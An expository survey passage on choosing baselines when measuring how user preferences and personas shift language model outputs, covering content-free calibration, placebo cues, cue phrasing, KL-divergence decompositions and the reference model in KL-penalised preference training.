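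In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) compared two baseline prompts by having GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how offensive or polite texts were. One prompt described the rater as a person of any gender, race, age, occupation and education, and the other had no description. They concluded that the two behaved alike because each prompt's ratings differed from those of various groups of human raters in much the same way. Two prompts could match in this way and still produce different ratings for many individual texts, so the result does not show that they are interchangeable as baselines.

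### Content-free inputs

The idea of using "N/A" as an empty value comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to correct a different problem. GPT-3, an early large language model, tended to favour certain answers whatever the input. In one task, it labelled film reviews as positive or negative after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text.

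"Calibrate Before Use" measured GPT-3's overall bias toward each label by replacing the review with "N/A", a content-free input. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The paper corrected for this by dividing each label's probability by its probability under the content-free input. For example, if GPT-3 gives "Positive" 60% for a real review, the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the label becomes negative. The experiments averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs: "N/A", the word MASK in square brackets, and an empty string. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

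Zhao and colleagues stress that the 61.8% is specific to one prompt. Other examples, another order or another format would give a different figure. A preference baseline also depends on its prompt, so a researcher who rewords the dinner request needs to run the "N/A" version again with the new wording. The correction assumes that a model with no input should find all labels equally likely, but measuring the effect of a preference doesn't require this assumption, because a researcher can measure a shift from 40 per cent chicken just as well as from 25 per cent.

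But "N/A" is not always free of content. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, tested the method on a task in which PaLM 2, a Google model, had to decide whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the sentence and the question, the model leaned towards saying that the sentence answered the question, apparently because the two texts were the same. Using random words from the data instead, as in the question "that What old rubisco's the did Which?", still produced a skewed estimate, perhaps because the model found accidental connections between the random words and the examples.

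A preference prompt with two empty fields could fail in the same way. If an app asks whether a user would like a restaurant, and both the user's favourite cuisine and the restaurant's cuisine are "N/A", the model might treat them as a perfect match. The baseline would then be too favourable, and adding a real preference would seem to make users like restaurants less in general.

Zhou and colleagues estimate the model's bias from real inputs instead. For a batch of M inputs x₁ to x_M in a context C, which includes the instructions and examples, they average the probability of each label y:

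p̂(y | C) = (1/M) Σ p(y | xᵢ, C)

They then divide each input's probabilities by these averages, or equivalently subtract the logarithms. This requires no correct labels or extra calls to the model. Over 13 classification tasks, this correction performed better on average than the others they tested. But the estimate depends on which inputs are in the batch. If 80% of the reviews are positive, the average probability of "Positive" will be high, and the correction will remove part of an accurate pattern. In the dinner example, the real inputs would be other users' dietary lines, so the no-preference baseline would become an average baseline.

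### What models write when the prompt is almost empty

A researcher might try to avoid all these choices by removing nearly everything from the prompt. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, did this with 16 open-weight models from four families. They wrote 36 short openings that name no subject, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", and some that consist only of punctuation. Each model generated 16,000 continuations of randomly chosen openings at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers then cut out passages that only repeated a phrase, and another model labelled the subject of each text.

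The texts covered a wide range of subjects, but the most common ones differed between model families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Together the two subjects made up 22.7% of the texts from Qwen models and 19.9% of those from DeepSeek. Llama models wrote most often about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Religion made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts, 2.6% of Qwen's, 1.9% of Llama's and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen models also often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou hypothesise that this is due to exam material in their training data.

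These results also required removing the chat template, the fixed text that marks which parts of a conversation come from the system, the user and the assistant. When Kwon and Zou left it in place, models often replied to an opening like "Let's think step by step." by asking what the user wanted to think about. An almost empty prompt therefore has at least two baselines, one in which the model continues a document and one in which it acts as an assistant. A study of what a deployed assistant tells its users has to keep the template.

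These subjects also don't show how a model handles an actual request. Legal texts made up less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's output, the lowest share of the four families, but Kwon and Zou note that GPT-OSS does not necessarily do worse on tests of legal knowledge. They attribute the mismatch to the difference between writing freely and responding to a task. The baseline prompt for the dinner question therefore has to include the question itself.

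If the system prompt contains both an instruction to be brief and a statement that the user is vegetarian, the baseline should keep the instruction. Removing the whole prompt will make the answers longer as well as more likely to include meat. Sometimes a researcher can't tell what remains in the prompt, because companies may add hidden instructions to the models they offer online. This was one reason Kwon and Zou used only open models. Even with open models, some chat templates insert a default system prompt when the developer supplies none, so omitting the system prompt and sending an empty one can give the model different text.

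### Placebo text

Almost any added text can change a model's answers, as "I love music" did in the album experiment. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a drug trial. Patients may feel better just because they took a pill, so researchers compare the drug with a pill that lacks the active ingredient. Similarly, if mentioning Japan in the prompt changes an answer, mentioning something else might have changed it too.

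They put a cue, a short piece of information about a person, in front of multiple-choice questions. Four kinds of cue relate to culture: a country, a personal name, a food the person likes, and a word for a relative. Five other kinds served as placebos: an illness, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Several of the placebos are preferences, but they should not affect the answers. Each kind of cue had 30 versions, such as 30 different planets, and five wordings.

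The researchers chose 50 questions from each of four datasets. The cultural cues should matter for EtiCor, which covers regional etiquette, and CALI, which tests inferences that depend on culture, but not for the science questions from MMLU or the common-sense moral judgments from ETHICS. Each of the four models answered 270,000 prompts.

A model's sensitivity to house numbers was measured by counting how often it chose each option on one question after each of the 30 numbers, then taking the variance of those counts across the numbers. If the model ignores house numbers, the counts are the same for all 30 and the variance is zero. A model that uses cues sensibly should have a high variance for cultural cues on cultural questions and a low variance everywhere else.

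Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern, and it was inconsistent on ETHICS. The answers of Llama 3, Mistral v0.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with placebos as with cultural cues, on both kinds of dataset. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared Llama 3's MMLU answers with and without a cue. Adding a cue changed as many as 15 of the 50 answers, although the questions were about science. Naming India changed seven answers, while naming biryani, the dish they chose to represent India, changed 14.

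Some of the longer replies show how an irrelevant cue can affect an answer. One question was whether it is acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses because you admire them. When the prompt described someone learning the programming language Groovy, Llama 3 assessed the grammar of the sentence and called it acceptable. When the language was Java, it treated the question as a moral one and answered that picking the roses was not acceptable.

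Not all of this variation is a placebo effect. An illness could be relevant to a biology question, and Mukherjee and colleagues note in their published abstract that some of the supposedly neutral datasets contain culturally sensitive questions. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract the chosen option from longer replies by Llama 3 and Mistral. In a manual check of 50 replies, three extractions did not match. Errors at that rate could account for a few of the 15 changed answers, but not most.

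Schäfer and colleagues tested placebo prompts on two later models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts told the model that it was a person with a certain height, zodiac sign, house number and favourite colour who enjoyed food, sleep or friends, with all these details chosen at random. They changed the ratings about as much as descriptions of a person's gender, race, age, occupation and education did. Later models may therefore need a placebo test even though GPT-4 was relatively steady in the earlier experiment.

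The effect of a cue can also depend on what else is in the prompt. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tests this in open models by combining a country, the USA or India, with a preference about risk, planning or social life that is either relevant or unrelated to the question. It then compares the size of the country's effect in the two cases. In Tülu, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, training reduced the country's effect alongside a relevant preference, relative to its effect alongside an unrelated one. In Qwen3.5, training increased this relative effect, and the results for OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 were unclear. A placebo shift measured in one model, with one set of surrounding text, may therefore be a poor estimate for another model or prompt.

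### Different cues for the same group

The wording of the preference affects the result as much as the wording of the baseline. For demographic personas, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common phrasings. They combine three ways to assign a role, such as "You are" and "Think of", with three ways to indicate the group: a label ("a Hispanic woman"), a structured description ("a person of gender female") or a name ("Ms. Garcia").

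Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested whether a study's conclusions depend on the cue used to convey a persona. The persona here describes the user, and the model is not supposed to imitate it. They conveyed the user's gender, race or age through a typical name or an explicit statement, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. They also used earlier conversations, some written by people from the group and some generated by a model. They asked seven models 1,666 questions with each cue and with none. The tasks included giving medical and legal advice, recommending salaries and judging who was at fault in a personal conflict.

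Overall, the cues produced similar answers, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. But they led to different conclusions about whether a model treats groups differently, which is what researchers usually want to know. Across 24 combinations of a task with gender, race or age, the groups got significantly different answers in one when the cue was a name in the system prompt, and in 20 when it was an explicit statement in the user's message. Conversations written by people, which the researchers consider the most realistic cue, produced significant differences in nine. Another cue led to exactly the same differences in only two of those nine.

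Different cues sometimes had opposite effects. In the conflict task, the models' accuracy tended to be higher for Black users than for White users when the cue was a conversation, and lower when it was an explicit statement. Recommended salaries were up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat an explicit statement as a request to tailor the answer. They report that Tonneau and colleagues, in concurrent work on the same question, found the strongest effects for dialect and explicit statements, and weaker ones for names and conversation histories.

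Explicit statements caused the most differences between groups, but names in the user's message and especially model-generated conversations moved the answers furthest from the no-persona baseline. Weeber and colleagues think this is because such contexts are unusual for models. If so, much of the distance from the baseline comes from the unusual context and has little to do with who the user is. A researcher could check this by adding a conversation of the same length that gives no hint about the user.

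The same may be true of preferences, which can also reach a model through a stored profile or earlier chats. Users rarely state their preferences explicitly, so a study that tests only explicit statements may overestimate how much preferences affect answers in ordinary use.

### Subtracting the placebo shift

The results of Schäfer and colleagues show that subtracting the shift caused by a placebo from the shift caused by a preference does not always isolate the effect of the preference's content. The table gives the average absolute change in a rating on the five-point scale, relative to prompts without information about the rater. Schäfer and colleagues report the demographic averages, and the placebo averages can be calculated from their more detailed figures.

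| Model and task | Demographic description | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, offensiveness | 0.19 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4o, politeness | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Claude, offensiveness | 0.16 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| Claude, politeness | 0.21 | 0.19 | +0.02 |

Three of the four differences are negative, although a description's effect can't be less than zero. Schäfer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that demographic descriptions influence ratings more systematically than placebos. Claude's politeness ratings, for instance, changed by 0.16 when the persona was aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 when it was over 65. No placebo value changed them by more than 0.21. The pattern is suggestive, but the researchers ran each experiment only once, so some of the change in every column is sampling noise.

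Averaging absolute changes also discards their direction. If a placebo raises a rating by one point and a demographic description lowers it by one point, both have a shift of 1, and subtracting one shift from the other gives zero even though the two ratings are two points apart.

The same thing happens with total variation distance, as the album experiment shows. With "I love music" as the placebo, the share of *The Dark Side of the Moon* at temperature 0.8 rose from 0.90 to 1.00, a distance of 0.10 from the baseline. For each preference, the table compares its distance from the baseline minus 0.10 with the actual distance between the answers after the placebo and after the preference.

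| What the model learns about the user | Distance from baseline | After subtracting 0.10 | Distance from placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for Eminem | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Thinks *Dark Side* is overrated | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Doesn't like Pink Floyd | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Doesn't like *Dark Side* | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Taste for Miles Davis | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

For the user who thinks the album is overrated, subtraction gives 0.06, less than a quarter of the actual distance. The placebo made the album more likely and the opinion made it less likely, so the actual distance is the sum of the two shifts, not their difference. For the Eminem fan, both texts had the same effect, so subtraction gives the right answer.

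In general, let R be the distribution with the placebo, and P and Q those without and with the preference, as before. Total variation distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so

|TV(P, Q) − TV(P, R)| ≤ TV(R, Q) ≤ TV(P, Q) + TV(P, R)

If a distance measure satisfies the triangle inequality, subtracting the smaller measured shift from the larger gives the smallest distance between placebo and preference that is compatible with both shifts. KL divergence does not satisfy this inequality, and Jensen-Shannon divergence satisfies it only after taking the square root, so subtracting raw values of either measure does not give a reliable minimum.

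Changes in the share of a single answer do subtract exactly, because they keep their sign. For each answer a,

Q(a) − R(a) = [Q(a) − P(a)] − [R(a) − P(a)]

For the user who doesn't like Pink Floyd, the preference changed the share of *The Dark Side of the Moon* by −0.72 from the baseline, and the placebo changed it by +0.10. The difference, −0.82, equals the drop from 1.00 with the placebo to 0.18 with the preference. Because the baseline P cancels out, a researcher can measure the effect of a preference's content by comparing the preference with the placebo. The no-preference prompt is needed only to measure the effect of adding text, regardless of its content.

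A single placebo may be unusual, as the difference between Groovy and Java shows. It is safer to write many irrelevant statements of the same length and form as the preference, then count how many move the answers at least as far from the baseline as the preference does. If none of 30 placebos does, the p-value is 1/31, or about 0.03, by the same formula as for a permutation test. With ten placebos, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so even a preference that changed every answer would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

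## Comparing users with each other or with their average

Comparing two users, like comparing with a placebo, doesn't require the no-preference prompt. The result can differ a lot from the distance to the model's default answers. For KL divergence, a formula shows exactly where the difference comes from.

### One context or two opposed ones

Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it gives every possible token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run a model twice on the same prompt P, once with a context C such as "I am a toddler" and once without it, and subtract the scores:

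F(x) = score(x | C, P) − score(x | ∅, P)

The difference F is largest for the tokens that the context favours most. They multiply it by a factor λ and add it to the score with the context:

score_λ(x) = score(x | C, P) + λF(x)

At λ = 0, the model writes as it normally would with the context in its prompt. At −1 it writes as if the context were absent, and positive values exaggerate the context's influence. When He and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat to explain Newton's second law to a toddler, higher values produced more giggling and exclamation marks. They also had 15 people rate film descriptions written for users who liked a certain genre, and the descriptions seemed more personalized as λ rose (rank correlation 0.67). These amplified answers show what the model associates with a context, but they overstate the context's ordinary effect, which is already fully present at λ = 0.

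The paper also has a formula for the probability of a text X, in which λ has a different meaning:

P_λ(X) ∝ P(X | ∅, P) × [P(X | C, P) / P(X | ∅, P)]^λ

Here λ = 0 removes the context and λ = 1 gives its ordinary effect, so the exponent would have to be 1 + λ to match the score formula. An appendix on combining several contexts also uses λ = 1 for the ordinary effect when it calculates scores. If each dish in the invented dinner table is a single token, λ = 1 raises lentil stew from 75 to 98 per cent under the score formula but leaves it at 75 per cent under the probability formula. Even with the corrected exponent, the probability formula is exact only for one token at a time, because the method rescales the probabilities after every token rather than once for the whole text.

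The same subtraction can be used as a measurement. For each token in a response, *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) takes the log probability with a persona minus the log probability without it. If the model wrote the responses itself with the persona in its prompt, the sum of these differences over a response, averaged across responses, is the KL divergence from the output with the persona to the output without it. *CoSteer* (2026) calculates the difference with a small model on the user's device and uses it to steer a large online model, so the personal context never leaves the device. The small model's difference stands in for the large model's, which nobody has measured.

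He and colleagues also use their method in reverse, to estimate which value of λ is most likely to have produced a given text. A high value means that the text strongly expresses the context. For this purpose they recommend a pair of opposed contexts. The statement "I am of low STEM proficiency" tells the model that the user is weak in science and mathematics, but it also announces the subject, so it makes any text about science more likely, including one written for experts. Subtracting the scores obtained with "I am of high STEM proficiency" removes this effect, and the scores without context cancel out:

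[score(x | C₊) − score(x | ∅)] − [score(x | C₋) − score(x | ∅)] = score(x | C₊) − score(x | C₋)

In the dinner example, "I'm vegetarian" and "I eat meat" both bring up diet, so comparing the answers they produce controls for the effect of raising the topic, which deleting the preference would not do. That effect cancels out only if both statements emphasize diet equally. The comparison also can't show which statement changed the answers, since "I'm vegetarian" could account for the whole difference even if "I eat meat" had no effect.

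Reversing a single context with a negative λ does not have the same effect as writing the opposite context. With "I am weak in STEM" and λ = −3, Llama 2 gave an ordinary textbook explanation of Newton's law rather than one aimed at a user who was good at science. He et al. suggest that the statement has several opposites, including average proficiency in STEM, interest in STEM, and proficiency in art, and that reversing it may produce a mixture of them.

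### Other users as the contrast

Many preferences, such as a taste for the Kinks, have no obvious opposite, but other users' tastes can provide a contrast. *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (2025) selects representative users, has a language model extract how a given user differs from them, and adds those differences to the prompt. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) argues that models are poor at extracting such differences from text and that other users' histories take up too much of the prompt. It instead subtracts embeddings to compare each user with others who engaged with similar items.

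In *Fleet Pilot*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare a user with other users through the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its output. They put a question the user asked in the past and the recorded response into two inputs. One also contains relevant items from the rest of the user's history, and the other contains items sampled from other users' histories. They record the activations as the model processes each input and average them over the response. The difference between the two averages is a direction that they can add to the activations when the user asks a similar question later.

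Because both inputs contain somebody's history, the effect of having any history should largely cancel out, as with the scrambled profile in the evaluator experiment. But Du and colleagues caution that the remaining difference reflects preferences only if everything else about the two histories balances out on average, and that topic, length and factual content may not.

They retrieve the user's own items for their relevance to the question but only sample the other users' items, so the two sides are likely to differ in topic. If the question is about dinner, the user's side may contain recipes and the other side reviews of headphones. The difference would then include the effect of reading about food, regardless of who wrote it. Retrieving the most relevant items from other users too would make the comparison fairer. The latent method does something similar by choosing users who engaged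 with similar items.

The method improves personalization. When it was used to write news headlines in an author's style, the headlines had a word overlap of 0.182 with the author's real ones, compared with 0.167 for the best result from putting examples in the prompt. A direction that mixes preferences with topic could also produce such an improvement, so the score doesn't show what the contrast measures.

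### The average baseline

A contrast with a few sampled users depends on who they happen to be. An average over all users does not. If p_u is the output distribution for user u, and w_u is that user's share of the population, the average baseline is

q*(a) = Σ w_u p_u(a)

This is the distribution someone would see if they collected the model's answers to everybody without knowing who had asked.

Now take any other baseline q, such as the default answers. For each answer, the logarithm that KL divergence averages splits into two parts:

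log(p_u / q) = log(p_u / q*) + log(q* / q)

We average each part over a user's answers, then over all users. On the left this gives the mean KL divergence from the users to q, and the first part on the right gives their mean divergence from q*. The last logarithm is the same for every user, so averaging it over all users' answers is the same as averaging it over q*, which gives the divergence from q* to q. The result is

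Σ w_u KL(p_u ‖ q) = Σ w_u KL(p_u ‖ q*) + KL(q* ‖ q)

*Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) calls this the compensation identity. It resembles the rule that the mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any point equals their variance plus the squared distance from their mean to that point. The first term on the right of the compensation identity depends only on how the users differ from each other. The second is zero when q equals q* and positive otherwise, so q* is the baseline closest to the users on average.

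Suppose two equally common kinds of user ask whether to order the curry. The model outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 for the first kind and 0.5 for the second, so the average baseline is 0.7. The table shows the KL divergences in bits for four possible defaults.

| Default probability of "yes" | First user to default | Second user to default | Mean | Difference between users | Average to default |
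|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.208 | 2.329 | 1.269 | 0.147 | 1.122 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.737 | 0.368 | 0.147 | 0.222 |
| 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.126 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.266 | 0.147 | 0.119 |

With a default of 0.9, the measured sensitivity to preferences is 0.368 bits. Only 0.147 bits of this come from the difference between the users, and the other 0.222 come from the default's distance from their average (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). The first user appears to have no influence because the default already suits them, but this user is further from the average than the second, at 0.168 bits against 0.126.

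Both measurements are correct. Adding the first user's preference to the prompt doesn't change the model's output, but that output may still differ from what other users get.

The choice matters most when comparing models. A model with a default of 0.99 would have a measured sensitivity of 1.269 bits, more than three times as much, even if it gave each user the same answers as before. A ranking of models by how far preferences move them from their defaults could therefore mainly reflect the defaults.

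The distance between the default and the average may be large because the default resembles one kind of user more than another, or because adding any profile changes the answers. The identity holds for every baseline, so a researcher can separate these causes by using the distribution with placebo text as q. If most of the distance disappears, the added text is the likely cause.

#### Limits of the identity

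The identity depends on using KL divergence from the users to the baseline. With total variation distance, the two users are 0 and 0.4 from the default of 0.9, so their mean distance is 0.2. Each user is 0.2 from the average baseline, which gives the same mean even though the default and the average are 0.2 apart. Any baseline between 0.5 and 0.9 would also give this mean. Total variation distance therefore cannot separate the difference between users from the position of the default as KL divergence does.

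The average baseline has the practical advantage of keeping KL divergence finite. In the album experiment, the divergence from the Kinks fan to the default was infinite, but an average that includes this fan gives some probability to every album the model recommended to them. The divergence from a user to the average is at most log₂(1/w_u), or 1 bit for each of two equally common users. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) proves that the divergence reaches this limit when the distributions being averaged don't overlap.

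The same property makes a user seem less unusual when there are few users. With two equally common users, each user's own answers make up half of the average, so each user's probability of "yes" differs from the average by 0.2 but from the other user's by 0.4. With 100 users, the effect is only 1%. Leaving the user out of the average avoids this effect, but then each user has a different baseline and the identity no longer applies.

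### Distances between pairs of users

Researchers can also compare users with each other, without a default or an average. If two users are equally common, the midpoint in the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average baseline, so the divergence between the two curry users is the same 0.147 bits. The number of pairs grows quickly as users are added. Comparing every pair among 200 users takes 19,900 comparisons, while comparing each user with the average takes 200.

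*Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (2025) uses pairwise distances to test whether a model's answers depend on details such as a user's age, which again stand in for preferences. Each answer gives probabilities for the five options of a survey question, and the distance between two users is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the answers the model gives them. To compare age groups, the paper finds a centre for each group, which is the distribution with the smallest total divergence from the answers for that group's members. The benchmark is the average divergence between these centres and the centre for all users. The divergence between the centres for people under 30 and people over 60 should be larger than this benchmark, and the divergence between the centres for people under 30 and people aged 30 to 40 should be smaller.

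Two groups on opposite sides of the overall centre will easily exceed such a benchmark. The two curry users are 0.147 bits apart but average only about 0.04 bits from the centre this method would find for them. Exceeding the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a difference is large. A better test would compare the result with those from random divisions of the same users into groups.

Pairwise distances also miss any change that all users share. If every profile lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.5, every pairwise distance and every difference from the average baseline would be zero, even though the profiles had changed everyone's answers substantially. The arbitrary preferences of Spohn and colleagues are also designed so that, on average, they don't reward changes shared by all users, such as longer or more polite answers.

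Whether this is a drawback depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how well a model distinguishes between users can ignore a change that all users share. But a company about to add profiles to its cooking app would want to know whether the profiles make all the suggestions worse, so it needs to compare the new suggestions with the app's current ones.

### Who belongs in the average

The average baseline depends on how common each kind of user is. Suppose that 90% of users resemble the first curry user and 10% the second, and that the model's answers to each kind stay the same. The average probability of "yes" is then 0.86, close to the default of 0.9. Mean sensitivity is 0.074 bits, down from 0.368 with equal weights. Of the 0.074 bits, 0.062 is difference between users and 0.012 is the default's distance from the average. That distance makes up 16% of the total, compared with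 60% with equal weights.

Equal weights are useful for checking whether a model serves small groups as well as large ones. Weights meant to describe actual use should reflect the people who ask the question, who may differ from users in general. For example, vegetarians may be a small minority of an app's users but make up most of those who ask how to cook tofu. Weighting people equally also gives a different result from weighting requests equally, since a few users may send a large share of the requests.

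If a study uses personas, its average describes a population that the researchers invented. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) chose each detail of their personas independently, giving every option in a category the same chance. One persona was a 33-year-old man born in Macao and living in Italy, with the highest income level and only an early childhood education, who owns or manages a farm. Equal sampling gives each group enough personas for comparisons, and the researchers don't claim that the set represents a real population. But the average of the personas' answers can't be used to estimate what a model tells its users on average.

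### Pooled personas and hidden shifts

Lee and colleagues tested whether personas change the moral views that models express. Between April and June 2024, they queried seven models: three versions of Claude 3, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3. The models answered two psychological questionnaires on six-point scales while adopting 200 personas, then did the same with two more sets of 200. On average, about 60% of answers fell on a single option.

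For the moral foundations questionnaire, they pooled the answers of all personas and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these and the answers given without a persona. They call this divergence "steerability". The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Moral dimension | Answers on the two most common options | Divergence from no-persona answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 90.6% | 0.288 |
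| Harm | 88.5% | 0.285 |
| Loyalty to one's group | 68.1% | 0.470 |
| Authority | 66.0% | 0.476 |
| Purity | 61.9% | 0.432 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models have an "inertia" that is strongest for harm and fairness. They report that these two dimensions differ from the other three in the same way in all seven models. This is true of how concentrated the answers are, but the pattern is less consistent for the divergences, which they list separately for six models. In three of the six (Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B), harm and fairness have the two lowest divergences. But in Claude 3 Sonnet, personas shifted answers about fairness more than answers about group loyalty.

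The scores from the three sets of personas correlated at about 0.99 or more in every model, which the researchers take as evidence that the pattern comes from the models rather than the personas. But the three sets are random samples from the same invented population. Three polls of 200 people from one town would also give similar averages, even if the people disagreed strongly. The correlation shows that 200 personas are enough for a stable average, but not that individual personas have little effect.

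The order of the questionnaire items seems to matter more. Lee and colleagues repeated the moral questionnaire in random order with 60 personas, and scored each dimension relative to the average of all the answers. Harm fell from +0.60 to +0.14, authority rose from −0.54 to −0.08, fairness rose from −0.29 to +0.04, and group loyalty fell from −0.05 to −0.35. Only purity stayed about the same, going from +0.28 to +0.25, which made it the highest score instead of harm. They describe the overall orientation as stable and report a correlation of 0.77 between the two orders, but the five pairs of scores they print correlate at only 0.49. The order therefore has to be the same with and without a persona, as does the answer format.

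A more basic problem is that pooling can hide shifts in opposite directions. If the default in the curry example is 0.7, one preference raises it to 0.9 and the other lowers it to 0.5. The pooled answers are again 0.7, so their distance from the default is zero, although both preferences changed the model's answers. In terms of the identity, this comparison measures only the average's distance from the default and leaves out the difference between users. Lee and colleagues interpret a low divergence to mean that personas fail to move the model, but it could also mean that personas move it in different directions.

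When answers are concentrated on a few options, pooling them can hide only limited differences between users. If 90% of all answers about fairness fall on two options, most personas must be giving similar answers. The difference between users can't exceed the entropy of the pooled answers, which is about 1.3 bits for fairness and 2.2 bits for purity, calculated from the researchers' measure of concentration. But even 1.3 bits is almost nine times the difference between the two curry users, so pooling could still hide considerable shifts.

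Comparisons between personas give more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues compared three models' answers to the second questionnaire, which covers personal values, by religion, ethnicity and sex. One of the three models was not among the original seven. The mean score for tradition ranged from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones. The largest difference between two religions was 1.42 standard deviations for tradition, but only 0.32 for universalism, the value closest to harm and fairness. Differences between the sexes were at most 0.17. Religion would tend to show a larger maximum difference than sex even by chance, because eight religious groups give 28 differences and two sexes give only one, but chance is hard to accept as the explanation for a difference as large as the one for tradition. The personas clearly changed the models' answers on some values,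 though the researchers note that the models may simply have reproduced stereotypes about religious people.

Each persona answered each question only once, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining variation comes from the personas. If 60% of the pooled answers to a question fall on one option, every persona may have a 60% chance of choosing it, in which case the personas make no difference. Or 60% of the personas may always choose it while the rest never do. Asking each persona the same question several times would distinguish the two cases.

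## The reference model in preference training

When preference data is in the prompt, researchers have to construct their own baseline. Preference training usually has a built-in baseline, the reference model, which is normally a copy of the starting model. The measured effect of preference data therefore depends on the data, the reference model, and the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model.

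### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability under the model in training. Let r(y) be a reward, a number that is higher for answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict this number from people's choices. They then look for the π that maximizes

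J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The sum is the average reward. The number β determines how much extra reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference model. (Logarithms in this section are natural unless the unit is bits.)

Without the penalty, the model's best strategy is to give the highest-reward answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. For example, if people liked lentil stew slightly more than any other dish, the model would suggest only lentil stew.

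To find the optimum with the penalty, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

If we put this into the objective, the reference model cancels out and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is π*. This distribution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results.

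### The same reward with two reference models

Suppose one reference model suggests lentil stew with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.05. The reward for stew is β log 4 higher than the reward for the other dishes, which all have the same reward. At the optimum, this multiplies the odds of stew (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) by four. The odds rise from 1 to 4 for the first model and from 1/19 to 4/19 for the second, so the probabilities become 0.80 and about 0.17.

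Both models have shifted by 1.39 in log odds. The shifts in probability are 0.30 and 0.12, and the KL divergences from the reference models are 0.28 and 0.15 bits. Someone who compared probabilities would conclude that the preference data had more than twice the effect on the first model, although both models received the same reward.

The next table keeps the reward fixed and changes β.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 0.50 | Starting from 0.05 |
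|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 2 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| As above | 4 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Half as large | 16 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| A tenth as large | about 1 million | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

A large β keeps each model close to its baseline. When β is very small, the reward far outweighs the baseline and the two models become almost identical. The comparison of probabilities then reverses, because the first model's probability has changed by 0.50 and the second's by 0.95. A study that reports how far preference training moved a model should therefore also report β.

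It is hard to train a model to give answers that the reference model almost never gives. If a dish has a probability of one in a million, multiplying its odds by four raises it to about four in a million, a change too small to notice in 50 or even 5,000 sampled answers. For the dish to become as likely as all the others together, its reward would have to exceed theirs by 13.8β, compared with 2.9β for a dish that starts at 0.05. A dish with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because giving it any probability would make the KL divergence infinite. An unchanged sample therefore doesn't show that the data contained no preference for an answer. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities could still detect the fourfold increase.

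### The reference model as a prior

Korbak and his co-authors interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. In their proof, they set β to 1 and treat exp(r(y)) as the probability that an answer y counts as good, which requires rewards of zero or less. Neither condition is very restrictive, because dividing the rewards by β in advance has the same effect as using a different β, and subtracting the same amount from every reward changes only Z.

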